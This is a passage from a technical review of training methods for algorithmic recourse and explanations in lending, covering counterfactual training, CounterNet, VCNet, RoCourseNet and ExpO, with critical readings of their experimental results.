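The proof starts from the weights that fit such data. Under the second premise, the difference between two classes' weights on a feature has the same sign as the difference between their averages. The next step uses the gradient above. A counterfactual starts from a member of another class, so early in training its value usually lies on that class's side of the real example. The energy difference therefore tends to strengthen the effect a feature already has. Protection stops this for the immutable feature, while the weight on a discriminating mutable feature continues to grow. (The published proof attributes part of the change to the weights of the original class, where its own formula gives a gradient of zero. This does not alter the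 direction of the result.)

This argument shows only the direction of one term's gradient at the start of training, not the weights that training ends with. In the worked example, the prediction loss pushes the weights toward a ratio of 1 to 2. The adversarial term may even work against protection. Its adversarial examples come from the same search, so they alter only mutable features, and training the model to resist them discourages large weights on those features.

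The proof also does not apply to the networks in the experiments, which have a hidden layer. In these networks, copying a value does not fully cancel the gradient. A hidden unit may be active for the real example and inactive for the counterfactual even when both have the same age, and the weight between age and that unit then still changes. Whether protection works in such networks has to be tested experimentally.

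### Cost and sensitivity in the experiments

Altmeyer and colleagues protected the first feature of each artificial dataset, age in the four tabular datasets (building age in the housing data), and the top and bottom five rows of pixels in MNIST. They compared the resulting networks with conventionally trained ones, keeping the protected features fixed during the search for counterfactuals for both. The search stopped when the probability of the target class reached 0.5, so a less confident network did not automatically produce counterfactuals deeper inside that class.

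They measured sensitivity with integrated gradients, a feature attribution method that adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. In the table, the baseline's result comes before each arrow.

| Dataset | Cost | Change in cost | Sensitivity to protected features | Share of counterfactuals that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated clusters | 4.48 → 3.75 | −16% | 30.69 → 0.21 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
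| Circles | 1.22 → 0.70 | −43% | 19.20 → 6.96 | 0.48 → 0.71 |
| Moons | 1.60 → 1.52 | −5% | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.98 → 1.00 |
| Overlapping clusters | 2.62 → 1.55 | −41% | 24.55 → 0.59 | 0.56 → 0.34 |
| Adult | 2.28 → 2.19 | −4% (not significant) | 0.74 → 0.48 | 0.99 → 0.70 |
| Californian housing | 2.46 → 1.37 | −44% | 0.05 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Cred | 2.29 → 2.70 | +18% | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.74 |
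| GMSC | 3.04 → 1.03 | −66% | 0.16 → 0.71 | 1.00 → 0.97 |
| MNIST | 53.42 → 72.08 | +35% | 0.35 → 0.17 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Cost fell by 18 per cent on average. But on the tabular data, cost and sensitivity do not move together as the theory predicts. On the housing data, cost fell by 44 per cent although the baseline hardly relied on age. On Cred, measured sensitivity to age dropped to zero, but cost rose. On GMSC, sensitivity more than quadrupled, yet cost fell further than on any other dataset. Something other than reduced reliance on age must account for much of the change in cost.

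Altmeyer and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the result on GMSC. The data may violate the proposition's assumptions, other parts of the loss may outweigh the protection, or the random reference input may be unsuitable for this dataset. If the last reason is correct, the GMSC result would not count against the theory, but the favourable scores would also be in doubt because they use the same kind of reference. For Cred and MNIST, they suggest that the extra cost of plausible counterfactuals outweighed the reduction from protection. This seems likely for MNIST, where tiny adversarial changes could alter the baseline's prediction. It is less convincing for Cred, where cost had fallen by 27 per cent when no feature was protected, although that comparison appears to have used a stricter stopping threshold.

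The sensitivity scores also need careful reading because the researchers rescaled them relative to the other features. On the tabular datasets and MNIST, the scores run from 0 to 1 across features, so a zero for age means that age scored lowest. It doesn't support the paper's claim that the network for Cred no longer considers age at all. On the artificial datasets, the score is the protected feature's attribution divided by the gap between the two features' attributions. If the protected feature's attribution is 0.50 and the other feature's is 0.48, the score is 25. The baseline's very high scores therefore mean that the two features contributed almost equally.

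As with plausibility, the averages leave out failed searches. The fall in cost for the overlapping clusters covers only the third of searches that succeeded, whereas nearly all succeeded on GMSC and the housing data. The evaluation also draws the original and target classes at random, so the costs include those of turning a predicted repayer into a predicted defaulter, which no applicant wants. Finally, the comparison changes the whole loss at once, so it doesn't show how much protecting features contributes. Measuring that would require a network with counterfactual training but no protected features, tested with age held fixed.

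### Recourse that withstands small changes in circumstances

Reliance on immutable features also makes recourse fragile, because a small shift in one of them can undo the applicant's work. The training term that *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* proposes against this is the Actionable Locally Linear Regularizer:

$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \mu_1 \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} \big|h(x+\delta) - \delta^\top \nabla_x h(x) - h(x)\big| + \mu_2 \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x h(x) \big\rVert$$

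Here $h(x)$ is the model's score, and $m$ is a mask that is 1 for features the person cannot act on and 0 for the rest. Training adds both parts to the prediction loss. The first part measures how far the score departs from linear near $x$. The second penalises the model's gradient on the features the person cannot act on. This reduces the model's sensitivity to them directly, whereas counterfactual training only stops one term from increasing it. As $\mu_2$ grows without limit, the model comes to use only actionable features.

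The reason for wanting a straight slope comes from linear classifiers. If the features do not affect one another, a change withstands every shift of length ε when it takes the score at least $\epsilon\lVert w \rVert$ past the threshold. With a curved score there is no such simple margin, because the score may drop sharply nearby. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also derive a limit on the extra cost of a robust change. If the features the person changes have no upper or lower limits,

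$$\frac{\text{extra cost}}{\text{original cost}} \leq \frac{\lVert w_A \rVert + \lVert w_U \rVert}{w_A^\top \theta}\,\epsilon$$

where $w_A$ and $w_U$ are the weights on actionable and unactionable features and θ is the original change. For a given change, smaller weights on unactionable features lower the limit.

With ε = 0.1 in the worked example, the average defaulter has to add a margin of 0.11 to her change of 1.25. If the rule ignores the immutable feature, she adds a margin of 0.10 to a change of 1.0. Most of the reduction in her total change therefore comes from the smaller original change rather than the smaller margin.

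Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran experiments on Compas, Adult, Bail, German credit data and a partly artificial loan dataset, with five random splits of each. They searched for changes that would still reverse a rejection after a shift of 0.1 standard deviations (1.36 years of age on Adult), and tested each change by attacking it. Compared with ordinary training, their regulariser raised the share of rejected people with robust recourse by up to 100 per cent, though the paper does not specify whether this means percentage points. Accuracy fell by up to 3 per cent on two datasets and not at all on the other three. Using only actionable features also helped, but often made the predictions poor.

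The cost of recourse was generally similar to or lower than under ordinary training. This comparison included only people who had recourse under both models, which avoids the selection problem in the results for counterfactual training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested neural networks with each part of the regulariser alone and found that both parts were necessary.

They describe the method as moving some of the burden of uncertainty from the applicant to the lender, who may have to accept less accurate predictions. Its value to applicants depends on which features the mask marks as actionable. On the German data, these were the duration and amount of the loan, chosen because they and age were the only features with continuous values. On Compas, the only actionable feature was again the number of prior crimes.

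### Proxies for protected features

Neither method prevents a model from recovering an immutable feature from others correlated with it. Suppose the lender in the worked example drops the immutable feature but records a proxy for it, equal to the immutable feature plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. If the immutable feature is age, the proxy might be the length of someone's credit history. The most accurate rule now gives the proxy a weight of 0.8 and the mutable feature a weight of 2, and it is right 86.3 per cent of the time. Someone at −2 on the immutable feature typically also has −2 on the proxy and has to raise the mutable feature by 1.8. She would have needed to raise it by 1.0 without the proxy and by 2.0 if the rule had used the immutable feature itself, so the proxy removes most of the benefit of dropping that feature.

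Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that proxies can defeat feature protection, since a proxy may be mutable in theory and the developer would then have no reason to protect it. Their proposition does not address this problem because it assumes that features are uncorrelated within a class. Protection could even increase reliance on a proxy such as credit history. The energy difference still acts on every unprotected feature, so if people who repay have longer credit histories, it would raise the weight on credit history.

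A developer who lists a proxy as mutable may also produce misleading advice. Telling a 25-year-old to lengthen her credit history by ten years amounts to telling her to wait until she is 35. Treating the proxy as immutable too would prevent this, but the lender would lose any information it provides about repayment beyond what age provides. Many features are partly under a person's control, so the set of permitted changes does not determine how far to reduce the model's reliance on each one.

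### Unequal burdens between groups

Training that shifts a model's reliance to mutable features favours people who can easily change those features. Altmeyer and colleagues give the examples of education and type of employer in the Adult data, which may be harder for underprivileged groups to change. A developer could therefore satisfy every actionability constraint and still leave one group with a much heavier burden.

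Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, train classifiers to reduce such differences. They define a group's recourse as the average distance between its rejected members and the decision boundary. Their main method uses a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary so as to leave a wide margin between the classes. It minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda \mathcal{E} + \nu \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{such that} \quad -\mathcal{E} \leq u \leq \mathcal{E}$$

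where $u$ is the difference between the two groups' average distances and each $\xi_i$ measures how far a training example violates the margin. Increasing λ brings the averages closer together. Who counts as rejected depends on the classifier, so the algorithm trains one, notes whom it rejects, and trains again with those people in the calculation.

The table shows how much the difference between the groups fell, for straight and for curved (polynomial) boundaries.

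| Dataset | Groups compared | Straight, training data | Straight, test data | Curved, training data | Curved, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Women and men | 80% | 0% | 91% | 23% |
| Credit-card customers | Married and others | 52% | 29% | 51% | 50% |
| Compas | Women and men | 84% | 16% | 99% | 23% |
| GMSC | Under 35 and older | 90% | 9% | 100% | 55% |

Accuracy dropped by no more than 1 per cent, but much of the improvement on the training data did not carry over to new people. This is unsurprising, because three of the datasets had samples of only 1,000 people, a fifth of whom were held out for testing, and Compas had 402 features. The results on the credit-card data, which had 5,000 people, were more consistent.

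For models whose boundary has no simple formula, Gupta and colleagues estimate each person's distance from it with local linear approximations. They then retrain the model with less weight on rejected people far from the boundary, which tends to move the boundary towards them. On test data, the difference between groups fell by 14 to 100 per cent, and accuracy fell by up to about 7 per cent. These figures are erratic. For logistic regression on GMSC, the difference fell by 20 per cent on the training data but by 100 per cent on the test data, which looks more like chance in a small sample than an effect of the method.

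The measure also doesn't account for which changes are possible. Gupta and colleagues deliberately leave out the set of permitted changes and, in their experiments, treat every feature as equally hard to change, so the smallest change that leads to approval may involve age or gender. For a linear classifier whose features have no limits, this understates the difficulty of recourse by the same factor for everyone, provided that both groups can change the same features, so equal distances still mean equal difficulty. This no longer holds if the decision boundary is curved or if one group finds a feature harder to change. The constraint also doesn't require anyone's recourse to improve, because moving the better-placed group further from approval reduces the difference too.

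*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) shows that fair predictions do not guarantee fair recourse. In its example, income determines who deserves a credit card, and the classifier is always right. Two groups have the same average income, which is also the approval threshold, but incomes vary more in one group. If incomes are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the classifier approves half of each group, but rejected people are on average 0.8 below the threshold in the first group and 1.6 below it in the second. Moving the threshold brings these average distances close together only if the classifier approves or rejects nearly everyone. According to the paper, the method of Gupta and colleagues can address unfair recourse only by changing the classifier, and it mismeasures the effort recourse requires because it ignores how one feature affects another.

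Equalising recourse repeatedly may also make advice unreliable over time. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulated a population whose members act on recourse, and applied Gupta and colleagues' regulariser as the classifier changed. In one published run, people initially had to increase the first of two features to get a positive decision. Fifteen steps later they had to decrease both, so anyone still following the original advice would have been moving away from a positive decision.

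## Training the classifier and the explanation generator together

A bank that uses a recourse loss or counterfactual training still has to run a search for every applicant who asks what she could change. It could instead train a second network, called a generator, alongside the classifier. The generator takes an applicant's data and outputs a counterfactual in a single pass. Guo, Nguyen and Yadav proposed this design for tabular data in *CounterNet* (2021; final version at KDD 2023). They argue that searching a finished classifier is slow, and that it balances validity and cost poorly because the search plays no part in the classifier's training.

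### CounterNet's architecture and loss

CounterNet consists of three small neural networks:

- The encoder compresses the input. On the Adult census data it turns 29 values into 10.
- The predictor computes the probability of each class from those 10 numbers.
- The generator takes the encoder's 10 numbers and 10 more from the predictor's last hidden layer, and expands them into a full set of 29 values, the counterfactual.

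During training, the algorithm also passes the counterfactual through the encoder and predictor to see how the prediction changes. If $f(x)$ is the score for an applicant with label $y$, and $x'$ is her counterfactual, the loss is

$$\lambda_1 \big(y - f(x)\big)^2 + \lambda_2 \big(f(x) - (1 - f(x'))\big)^2 + \lambda_3 \lVert x - x' \rVert^2$$

The three terms cover prediction, validity and cost, with weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.1. The validity term pushes the counterfactual's score towards one minus the original score. An applicant with a score of 0.4 should get a counterfactual that scores 0.6, and one with a score of 0.05 should get one that scores 0.95. The applicants with the lowest scores therefore receive advice that takes them well past the threshold, with larger changes than they need for approval.

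### Why the gradients conflict

Guo and colleagues prove that the prediction and validity terms push the weights in opposite directions when the classifier is right about someone and her counterfactual is very close to her original input. In that case $f(x') \approx f(x)$, and the gradients of the two terms are

$$2\big(f(x) - y\big)\nabla_\theta f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad 4\big(2f(x) - 1\big)\nabla_\theta f(x)$$

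Suppose an applicant defaulted, so $y = 0$, and her score is 0.2. The factor in front of $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ is 0.4 for the prediction term and −2.4 for the validity term, or −0.48 after weighting. The prediction term lowers her score, but the validity term raises it slightly more strongly. Two nearly identical inputs can have scores that add up to 1 only if both are near 0.5, so the validity term pulls her score towards 0.5. The two terms balance at a score of 0.22, and the classifier cannot become more confident than that about her. The conflict weakens as the counterfactual moves away from her original input, because the network can then score the two inputs separately.

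The network can also reduce the validity term by making its score change steeply between the two inputs. Guo and colleagues show that this makes the classifier more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

CounterNet avoids both problems by updating the weights twice per batch. The first update uses only the prediction term and adjusts the encoder and predictor. The second uses the validity and cost terms and adjusts only the generator. In an earlier version of the paper, Guo and colleagues let the second update change every weight. When they tried a single update on the whole loss, the share of valid counterfactuals on the Adult dataset was 0.64, compared with 1.00 for the two-step procedure.

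With this solution, the explanation terms no longer affect the classifier, which learns from the prediction loss alone, as a baseline model would. CounterNet therefore cannot provide recourse where the classifier allows none, or stop the classifier from accepting unrealistic inputs. It is more like a fast search than like the recourse loss of Ross and colleagues.

### Accuracy, validity, cost and speed

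The main experiments used Adult, the credit-card data, HELOC (10,459 applications for credit secured on a home) and OULAD (32,593 online students, labelled by whether they dropped out). Guo and colleagues compared CounterNet with eight other methods, which explained a classifier with the same encoder and predictor as CounterNet. The table shows the results for CounterNet and for Wachter and colleagues' search method. Cost is the average absolute change per feature, with numerical features scaled to between 0 and 1.

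| Dataset | Accuracy, baseline → CounterNet | Valid share, Wachter → CounterNet | Cost, Wachter → CounterNet | Milliseconds per counterfactual, Wachter → CounterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.831 → 0.828 | 0.76 → 1.00 | 0.202 → 0.196 | 1,432 → 0.64 |
| Credit cards | 0.813 → 0.819 | 0.92 → 1.00 | 0.123 → 0.132 | 1,358 → 0.39 |
| HELOC | 0.717 → 0.716 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.154 → 0.125 | 1,340 → 0.44 |
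| OULAD | 0.934 → 0.929 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.101 → 0.075 | 1,706 → 0.79 |

Accuracy hardly changed, as expected when the explanation terms do not affect the classifier. At the rates for Adult, running the search one counterfactual at a time would take more than 16 days to produce a million, while CounterNet would take 11 minutes. Most of this speedup comes from using a generator at all, since the three fastest rival generators needed only 1 to 3 milliseconds per counterfactual. Each pass through the data takes about three times as long when training CounterNet as when training the classifier alone.

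The smaller distance is surprising, because the Wachter search minimises distance separately for each person and should be hard to beat. Its settings may have worsened its results. Guo and colleagues ran it for at most 1,000 steps and then converted each categorical feature to a single category. Six of Adult's eight features are categorical, so this conversion may have undone many successful changes.

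CounterNet did less well outside two-class tabular data. On a dataset with seven types of forest, its accuracy was 0.887, against 0.911 for the baseline. More of its counterfactuals were valid than those found by the search, but they were about twice as far from the original inputs. When Guo and colleagues applied it to images of ones and sevens, only 52 per cent of its counterfactuals were valid.

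CounterNet can keep immutable features fixed. When Guo and colleagues did this on three datasets, validity did not fall, and the distance between inputs and their counterfactuals changed by less than 0.01. However, a small distance does not mean the change takes little effort. In the paper's example from the Adult dataset, the counterfactual that raises a person's predicted income above $50,000 replaces a high-school education with a doctorate and cuts weekly working hours from 48 to 33.5. CounterNet represents education as unordered categories, so a doctorate is as far from a high-school diploma as any other level is.

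### Joint against separate training

To test the value of joint training, Guo and colleagues trained the classifier first, froze it, and then trained the generator. At least 99 per cent of counterfactuals were still valid, but they required larger changes to the input. Joint training made these changes smaller on every dataset, by 29 per cent on Adult, 47 per cent on the credit-card data, 18 per cent on HELOC and 24 per cent on OULAD.

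Guo and colleagues attribute this to the information the generator receives about the decision boundary during joint training. That explanation is incomplete, because a generator trained after the classifier can use the finished boundary, and the classifier learns from the same loss in both cases. The generator may benefit from adapting to the boundary as it forms. It may also have received more or better-tuned updates. Repeating the comparison with equal numbers of generator updates and several random starting points would help separate these explanations.

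### More realistic counterfactuals with VCNet

None of CounterNet's loss terms rewards plausibility. *VCNet* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by using a conditional variational autoencoder as the generator. It compresses a person's features into a short code, then reconstructs them from the code and the classifier's predicted probabilities. Because the probabilities already carry the class information, the code can record everything else. To produce a counterfactual, VCNet keeps the code, replaces the probabilities with those of the desired class, and reconstructs the features.

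VCNet's loss combines the ordinary prediction loss, the reconstruction error and a term that keeps the codes close to a normal distribution. VCNet never trains on counterfactuals, so its loss has no validity term that could conflict with prediction, and a single update is enough. The classifier and the generator share their first layers, so the reconstruction error still affects what the classifier learns.

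The next table compares VCNet with CounterNet on six datasets. The first results column gives the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest real example of its assigned class, divided by the average distance between real examples of that class. The last column compares VCNet with a version in which Guyomard and colleagues trained the generator after the classifier.

| Dataset | Relative distance to nearest real example, CounterNet → VCNet | Cost, CounterNet → VCNet | Valid share for VCNet, separate → joint training |
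|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.31 → 0.04 | 7.16 → 7.71 | 0.84 → 1.00 |
| OULAD | 0.46 → 0.38 | 11.96 → 11.66 | 0.74 → 1.00 |
| HELOC | 0.49 → 0.23 | 4.41 → 5.60 | 0.77 → 1.00 |
| Student grades | 0.73 → 0.70 | 19.86 → 19.90 | 0.46 → 0.96 |
| Titanic survival | 0.80 → 0.71 | 15.15 → 15.43 | 0.38 → 0.92 |
| Breast cancer | 0.72 → 0.28 | 1.51 → 5.27 | 0.59 → 1.00 |

VCNet's counterfactuals were closer to real examples than CounterNet's on all six datasets, and the difference was clear on Adult, HELOC and the breast-cancer data. They required larger changes to the input on five of the datasets. VCNet's accuracy was at most 2 percentage points lower than CounterNet's. Guo and colleagues later tested VCNet as a rival method, measuring realism by the plain distance to the nearest training example. They also found VCNet's counterfactuals more realistic than CounterNet's on Adult, HELOC and the credit-card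 data, which is more convincing coming from a competitor, but less realistic on OULAD.

Joint training matters more for VCNet than for CounterNet, because many counterfactuals from VCNet's separately trained version were invalid. Guo and colleagues classed VCNet as a method for explaining classifiers that are already trained, yet reported perfect validity on all four of their datasets, so they may have used the jointly trained version.

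VCNet's main weakness for recourse is that it has no constraints on which features may change. For example, it could generate a counterfactual that requires a 25-year-old applicant to be 40. Guyomard and colleagues leave such constraints to future work.

### Counterfactuals that stay valid after a model update

A counterfactual can also become useless when the bank retrains its classifier on new data. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *RoCourseNet*, extended CounterNet to prepare for this. Their loss replaces the validity term with one that tests each counterfactual on a hypothetical updated classifier:

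$$\min_{\theta,\, \theta_g} \; \lambda_1 L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{cost}} + \lambda_2 \max_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell\big(f_{\theta'(\delta)}(x'_i),\, 1 - f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_g$ are the generator's weights, and $\theta'(\delta)$ are the weights the classifier would have after training on shifted data, where each example $x_i$ becomes $x_i + \delta_i$. No feature may shift by more than ε. The inner problem is to find the shift that makes the most counterfactuals fail, and the outer problem is to train a classifier and generator that do well even under that shift.

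Suppose a classifier uses only debt and sets its threshold halfway between the average repayer's debt of €8,000 and the average defaulter's debt of €20,000. The threshold is €14,000, so advice to reduce debt to €13,900 is valid. If every debt in the next training set is €1,000 lower, the threshold falls to €13,000 and the advice fails. With ε set to €1,000, the outer problem favours advice to reduce debt below €13,000 from the start.

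Solving the inner problem exactly would require retraining the classifier for every possible shift, so RoCourseNet approximates the solution. The algorithm copies the classifier, shifts the data at random, trains the copy on the shifted data for a few steps, and adjusts the shifts so that more counterfactuals fail. It repeats this several times before updating the generator.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that contain real shifts: about 450,000 US business loans from 16 different years, the German credit data before and after a correction, and student records from two schools. They trained a classifier on one part of each dataset and checked its counterfactuals on classifiers trained on the other parts. One of the comparison methods, ROAR, searches for counterfactuals meant to stay valid when a linear approximation of the model changes.

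| Method | Business loans: cost | Valid after update | German credit: cost | Valid after update | Students: cost | Valid after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 7.39 | 0.885 | 4.64 | 0.772 | 15.24 | 0.673 |
| ROAR | 7.65 | 0.918 | 4.86 | 0.792 | 11.93 | 0.820 |
| CounterNet | 6.75 | 0.639 | 5.72 | 0.706 | 18.62 | 0.859 |
| RoCourseNet | 6.61 | 0.969 | 6.90 | 0.964 | 16.51 | 1.000 |

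RoCourseNet's counterfactuals remained valid most often on all three datasets. They also required the smallest changes on the business loans, but on the German data they required larger changes than those of any other method. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the German and student datasets, and found that more training data improved the balance between the size of the changes and validity on the business loans. In the abstract, they claim an advantage of at least 10 per cent over the best rival, but on the business loans the lead over ROAR is only about 5 percentage points.

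CounterNet did worst on the business loans, where more than a third of its counterfactuals failed after an update. Its validity term may contribute, since it gives an applicant just below the threshold a counterfactual just above it.

The test is realistic in that it uses actual changes in data, but for the business loans it includes classifiers trained on earlier years as well as later ones, and only the later ones matter to an applicant. The method also covers only shifts of up to ε in the existing features, so it does not protect applicants if the bank adds a feature or tightens its lending policy.

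This kind of robustness does not require training the classifier and generator together. Guo and colleagues applied the same procedure to a simple generator for an already trained classifier, and the share of its counterfactuals that remained valid after an update rose from 60.7% to 90.6%.

### Choosing between a generator and a search

Once trained, CounterNet gives two applicants with identical records the same advice, whereas a search with random starting points may not. But CounterNet is less flexible than a search, because its generator has learned one set of constraints for everybody. With a search, an applicant who cannot work longer hours can ask the bank to rerun it with that feature fixed. CounterNet also returns only one option rather than a diverse set, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

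CounterNet also requires a neural network, while many lenders use boosted trees. Guo and colleagues suggest training CounterNet's predictor to imitate an existing model. When they tested this, 98 to 99 per cent of the counterfactuals were valid, but their cost was slightly higher on three of the four datasets. Altmeyer and colleagues' counterfactual training also needs gradients, but it doesn't require a particular architecture. Unlike CounterNet, it changes what the classifier learns.

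### Whether a generator explains the classifier

CounterNet's loss rewards the generator for small changes that flip the classifier's prediction, and adversarial examples are changes of this kind. Guo and colleagues call CounterNet's counterfactuals highly realistic because they lie close to the training data. On Adult, the average distance to the nearest training example was 0.64 for CounterNet and 0.57 for the Wachter search, which does nothing to make its results realistic. The two were almost equal on the credit-card data, and CounterNet did better on HELOC and OULAD. These results do not show that CounterNet avoids the unrealistic inputs a search would find.

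Like REVISE, VCNet risks generating realistic-looking counterfactuals that don't reflect what the classifier has learned. When the generator and classifier were trained separately, many counterfactuals were invalid, which shows that the two models can represent a class differently. Joint training aligns them on the final prediction, but most of the changes in a counterfactual may still be unrelated to why the classifier's prediction changed.

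None of the three papers measures faithfulness. A simple check would be to undo the changes in each counterfactual one at a time and see which ones the classifier's prediction depends on. For example, an applicant's counterfactual might lower her debt and raise her income when lowering her debt alone would get her the loan. The advice to earn more would then come from the generator, not from how the bank decides. Comparing the counterfactuals with samples drawn from the classifier, as in the tests of ECCCo, would show whether they also reflect what the classifier has learned about typical inputs.

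## Training for accurate local explanations, and what people can do with them

A bank can give a rejected applicant a local explanation instead of a finished counterfactual. A local explanation is a simple rule that approximates the model for inputs close to hers, and she can use it to work out what to change. The rule is usually linear. For example, each €1,000 of debt she repays might add 0.04 to her score. If the model's score curves or jumps near her inputs, no linear rule fits it well, and the bank may still reject her after she makes changes based on the rule.

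Training for recourse can make this worse, since the recourse loss of Ross and colleagues may make networks less linear. By contrast, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) introduces ExpO, which adds an explanation term to the training loss to make a model easier to approximate with a linear rule.

### Fidelity and stability

Let $g$ be the linear rule for an input $x$, and let $N_x$ be its neighbourhood, a distribution of inputs around $x$. The neighbourhood fidelity of the rule is its average squared error there:

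$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\Big[\big(g(x') - f(x')\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower values are better. Some researchers check the error only at $x$, but a rule can match the model there and still be wrong about every change the applicant might make.

Stability measures how much the explanation changes between neighbours. If $e(x, f)$ is the explanation of model $f$ at $x$, it is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\Big[\lVert e(x, f) - e(x', f) \rVert_2^2\Big]$$

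Again, lower is better. When this value is high, two applicants with almost the same record can receive quite different rules.

### How ExpO penalises a poor fit

Instead of running a full explanation method in every round, ExpO's fidelity regulariser uses a simpler substitute:

1. It draws $m$ neighbours of a training example by adding random noise to the features.
2. It computes the model's prediction for each neighbour.
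3. It fits a linear rule to these predictions by least squares.
4. It adds the average squared residual, multiplied by the penalty weight λ, to the prediction loss.

The term for one example is therefore

$$R(x) = \min_\beta \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(f_\theta(x'_j) - \beta^\top x'_j\big)^2$$

The regulariser is indifferent to which features the rule names, unlike methods that supervise feature attributions.

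Take an invented model that scores the applicant on her debt alone. She owes €20,000, her score is 0.40, and the bank approves scores of 0.42 or more. The table shows five neighbours and the best-fitting line. The last column gives the scores after an update that moves each one halfway to the line. (Real training changes the weights, so it moves the scores only indirectly.)

| Debt | Score | Line | Residual | Score after the update |
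|---|---|---|---|---|
| €18,000 | 0.30 | 0.42 | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| €19,000 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| €20,000 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| €21,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| €22,000 | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.23 |

According to the line, repaying €2,000 would bring her score to 0.42 and get her the loan. It would actually lower her score to 0.30, although repaying €1,000 would have got her the loan. The update leaves the line where it was and halves the residuals, so the penalty drops from 0.0072 to 0.0018. Further updates would make the scores almost linear, unless the peak at €19,000 matched a real pattern in the data and flattening it would raise the prediction loss too much.

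If the scores followed a perfectly straight line, the advice would be correct, but she would need to repay €2,000 instead of €1,000. ExpO makes explanations more accurate, but it doesn't make recourse easier or more common.

The stability regulariser is simpler still:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(f_\theta(x'_j) - f_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

The stability penalty applies to changes in the model's output instead of changes in the explanation. The straight line in the example has a fidelity penalty of zero but a stability penalty of 0.0032. Only a flat score would reduce the stability penalty to zero, and repaying debt would then not change the score, so this term would work against recourse in loan decisions. Plumb and colleagues used it only on images of handwritten digits, where it reduced the measured instability of the explanations from 6.94 to 0.0008 and left accuracy at 99 per cent.

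### Effects on explanations and accuracy

The main experiments covered seven regression datasets, with 20 trials on each. Plumb and colleagues rescaled every feature and outcome to a variance of 1. In the next table, each arrow points from the result for ordinary training to the result with the fidelity regulariser. All the explanations come from LIME, a widely used method that fits a linear rule around each input. Lower values are better throughout.

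| Dataset | Prediction error | Neighbourhood fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.041 → 0.011 | 0.0011 → 0.0001 |
| Communities | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 | 0.0220 → 0.0050 |
| Housing | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 | 0.0047 → 0.0012 |
| Music | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.112 → 0.066 | 0.0110 → 0.0023 |
| Red wine | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.003 | 0.0013 → 0.0001 |
| Song release years | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 | 0.0368 → 0.0017 |

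On the seventh dataset, the true relationship is almost linear and all errors were tiny. Explanations improved on every dataset in the table, and predictions were hardly less accurate. The paper puts the smallest gains in fidelity at about 25 per cent, which is slightly too high, since neighbourhood fidelity with MAPLE, a second explanation method, improved by 22 to 23 per cent on the communities and music data. On a medical dataset of 9,104 patients, accuracy in predicting deaths in hospital went from 83.0 to 83.4 per cent, while LIME's error fell by more than two-thirds.

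Accuracy was good partly because Plumb and colleagues tried six values of λ for each dataset and kept the one with the best predictions on validation data. A developer who wants still better explanations has to accept lower accuracy. On breast-cancer data, a λ high enough to reduce accuracy cut LIME's error from 0.1 to 0.0035. Common penalties on large model weights had almost no effect on explanation quality, so encouraging simplicity in general cannot replace the fidelity term.

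How reliable the advice is depends on the size of the neighbourhood. The evaluation used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and training used 0.5. Ross and colleagues let applicants change each feature by up to 0.75 standard deviations, well outside the region where the fidelity scores apply. But Plumb and colleagues found that the error on the housing data grew only slowly as they widened the neighbourhood. The noise also does not depend on which combinations of features occur in reality, so some neighbours may be implausible.

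The regulariser takes a lot of computation when there are many features, because the least-squares fit needs at least as many neighbours as there are features. A faster version varies one randomly chosen feature at a time, but it improved explanations less on average.

### A test with people

Unusually, ExpO's developers tested whether people could use its explanations. They recruited 60 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each participant had to raise a model's predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time by a fixed amount. After every change, they saw the new prediction and a new explanation, which showed how much changing each feature should change the price. The interface hid the features' names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about houses.

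Each participant played five rounds with two models side by side, one trained normally and one with ExpO, starting from the same house. The researchers randomised which model appeared first. They excluded six people who had taken an extreme number of steps in at least one round, probably by clicking at random.

The remaining 54 participants needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO model, 30 per cent fewer than the 11.45 they needed with the normal one (p = 0.001). When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO's, 11 chose the normal model's and 15 had no preference. A simple program that relied only on the explanations also finished faster with ExpO, which makes it less likely that participants were responding to something else in the display. Some of those who preferred the normal model said it made the target easier to hit. Plumb and colleagues think its erratic predictions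 sometimes jumped into the target range by luck.

This is good evidence that a training term can make explanations more useful for changing a prediction. But the task was much easier than applying for a loan. Every change was possible and equally easy, and a participant who took a wrong step wasted only one click before getting new advice. A borrower might spend a year on the first step, so accurate advice would matter more to her than it did in the experiment, but she would also face obstacles that the experiment removed.

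### Penalising long decision paths

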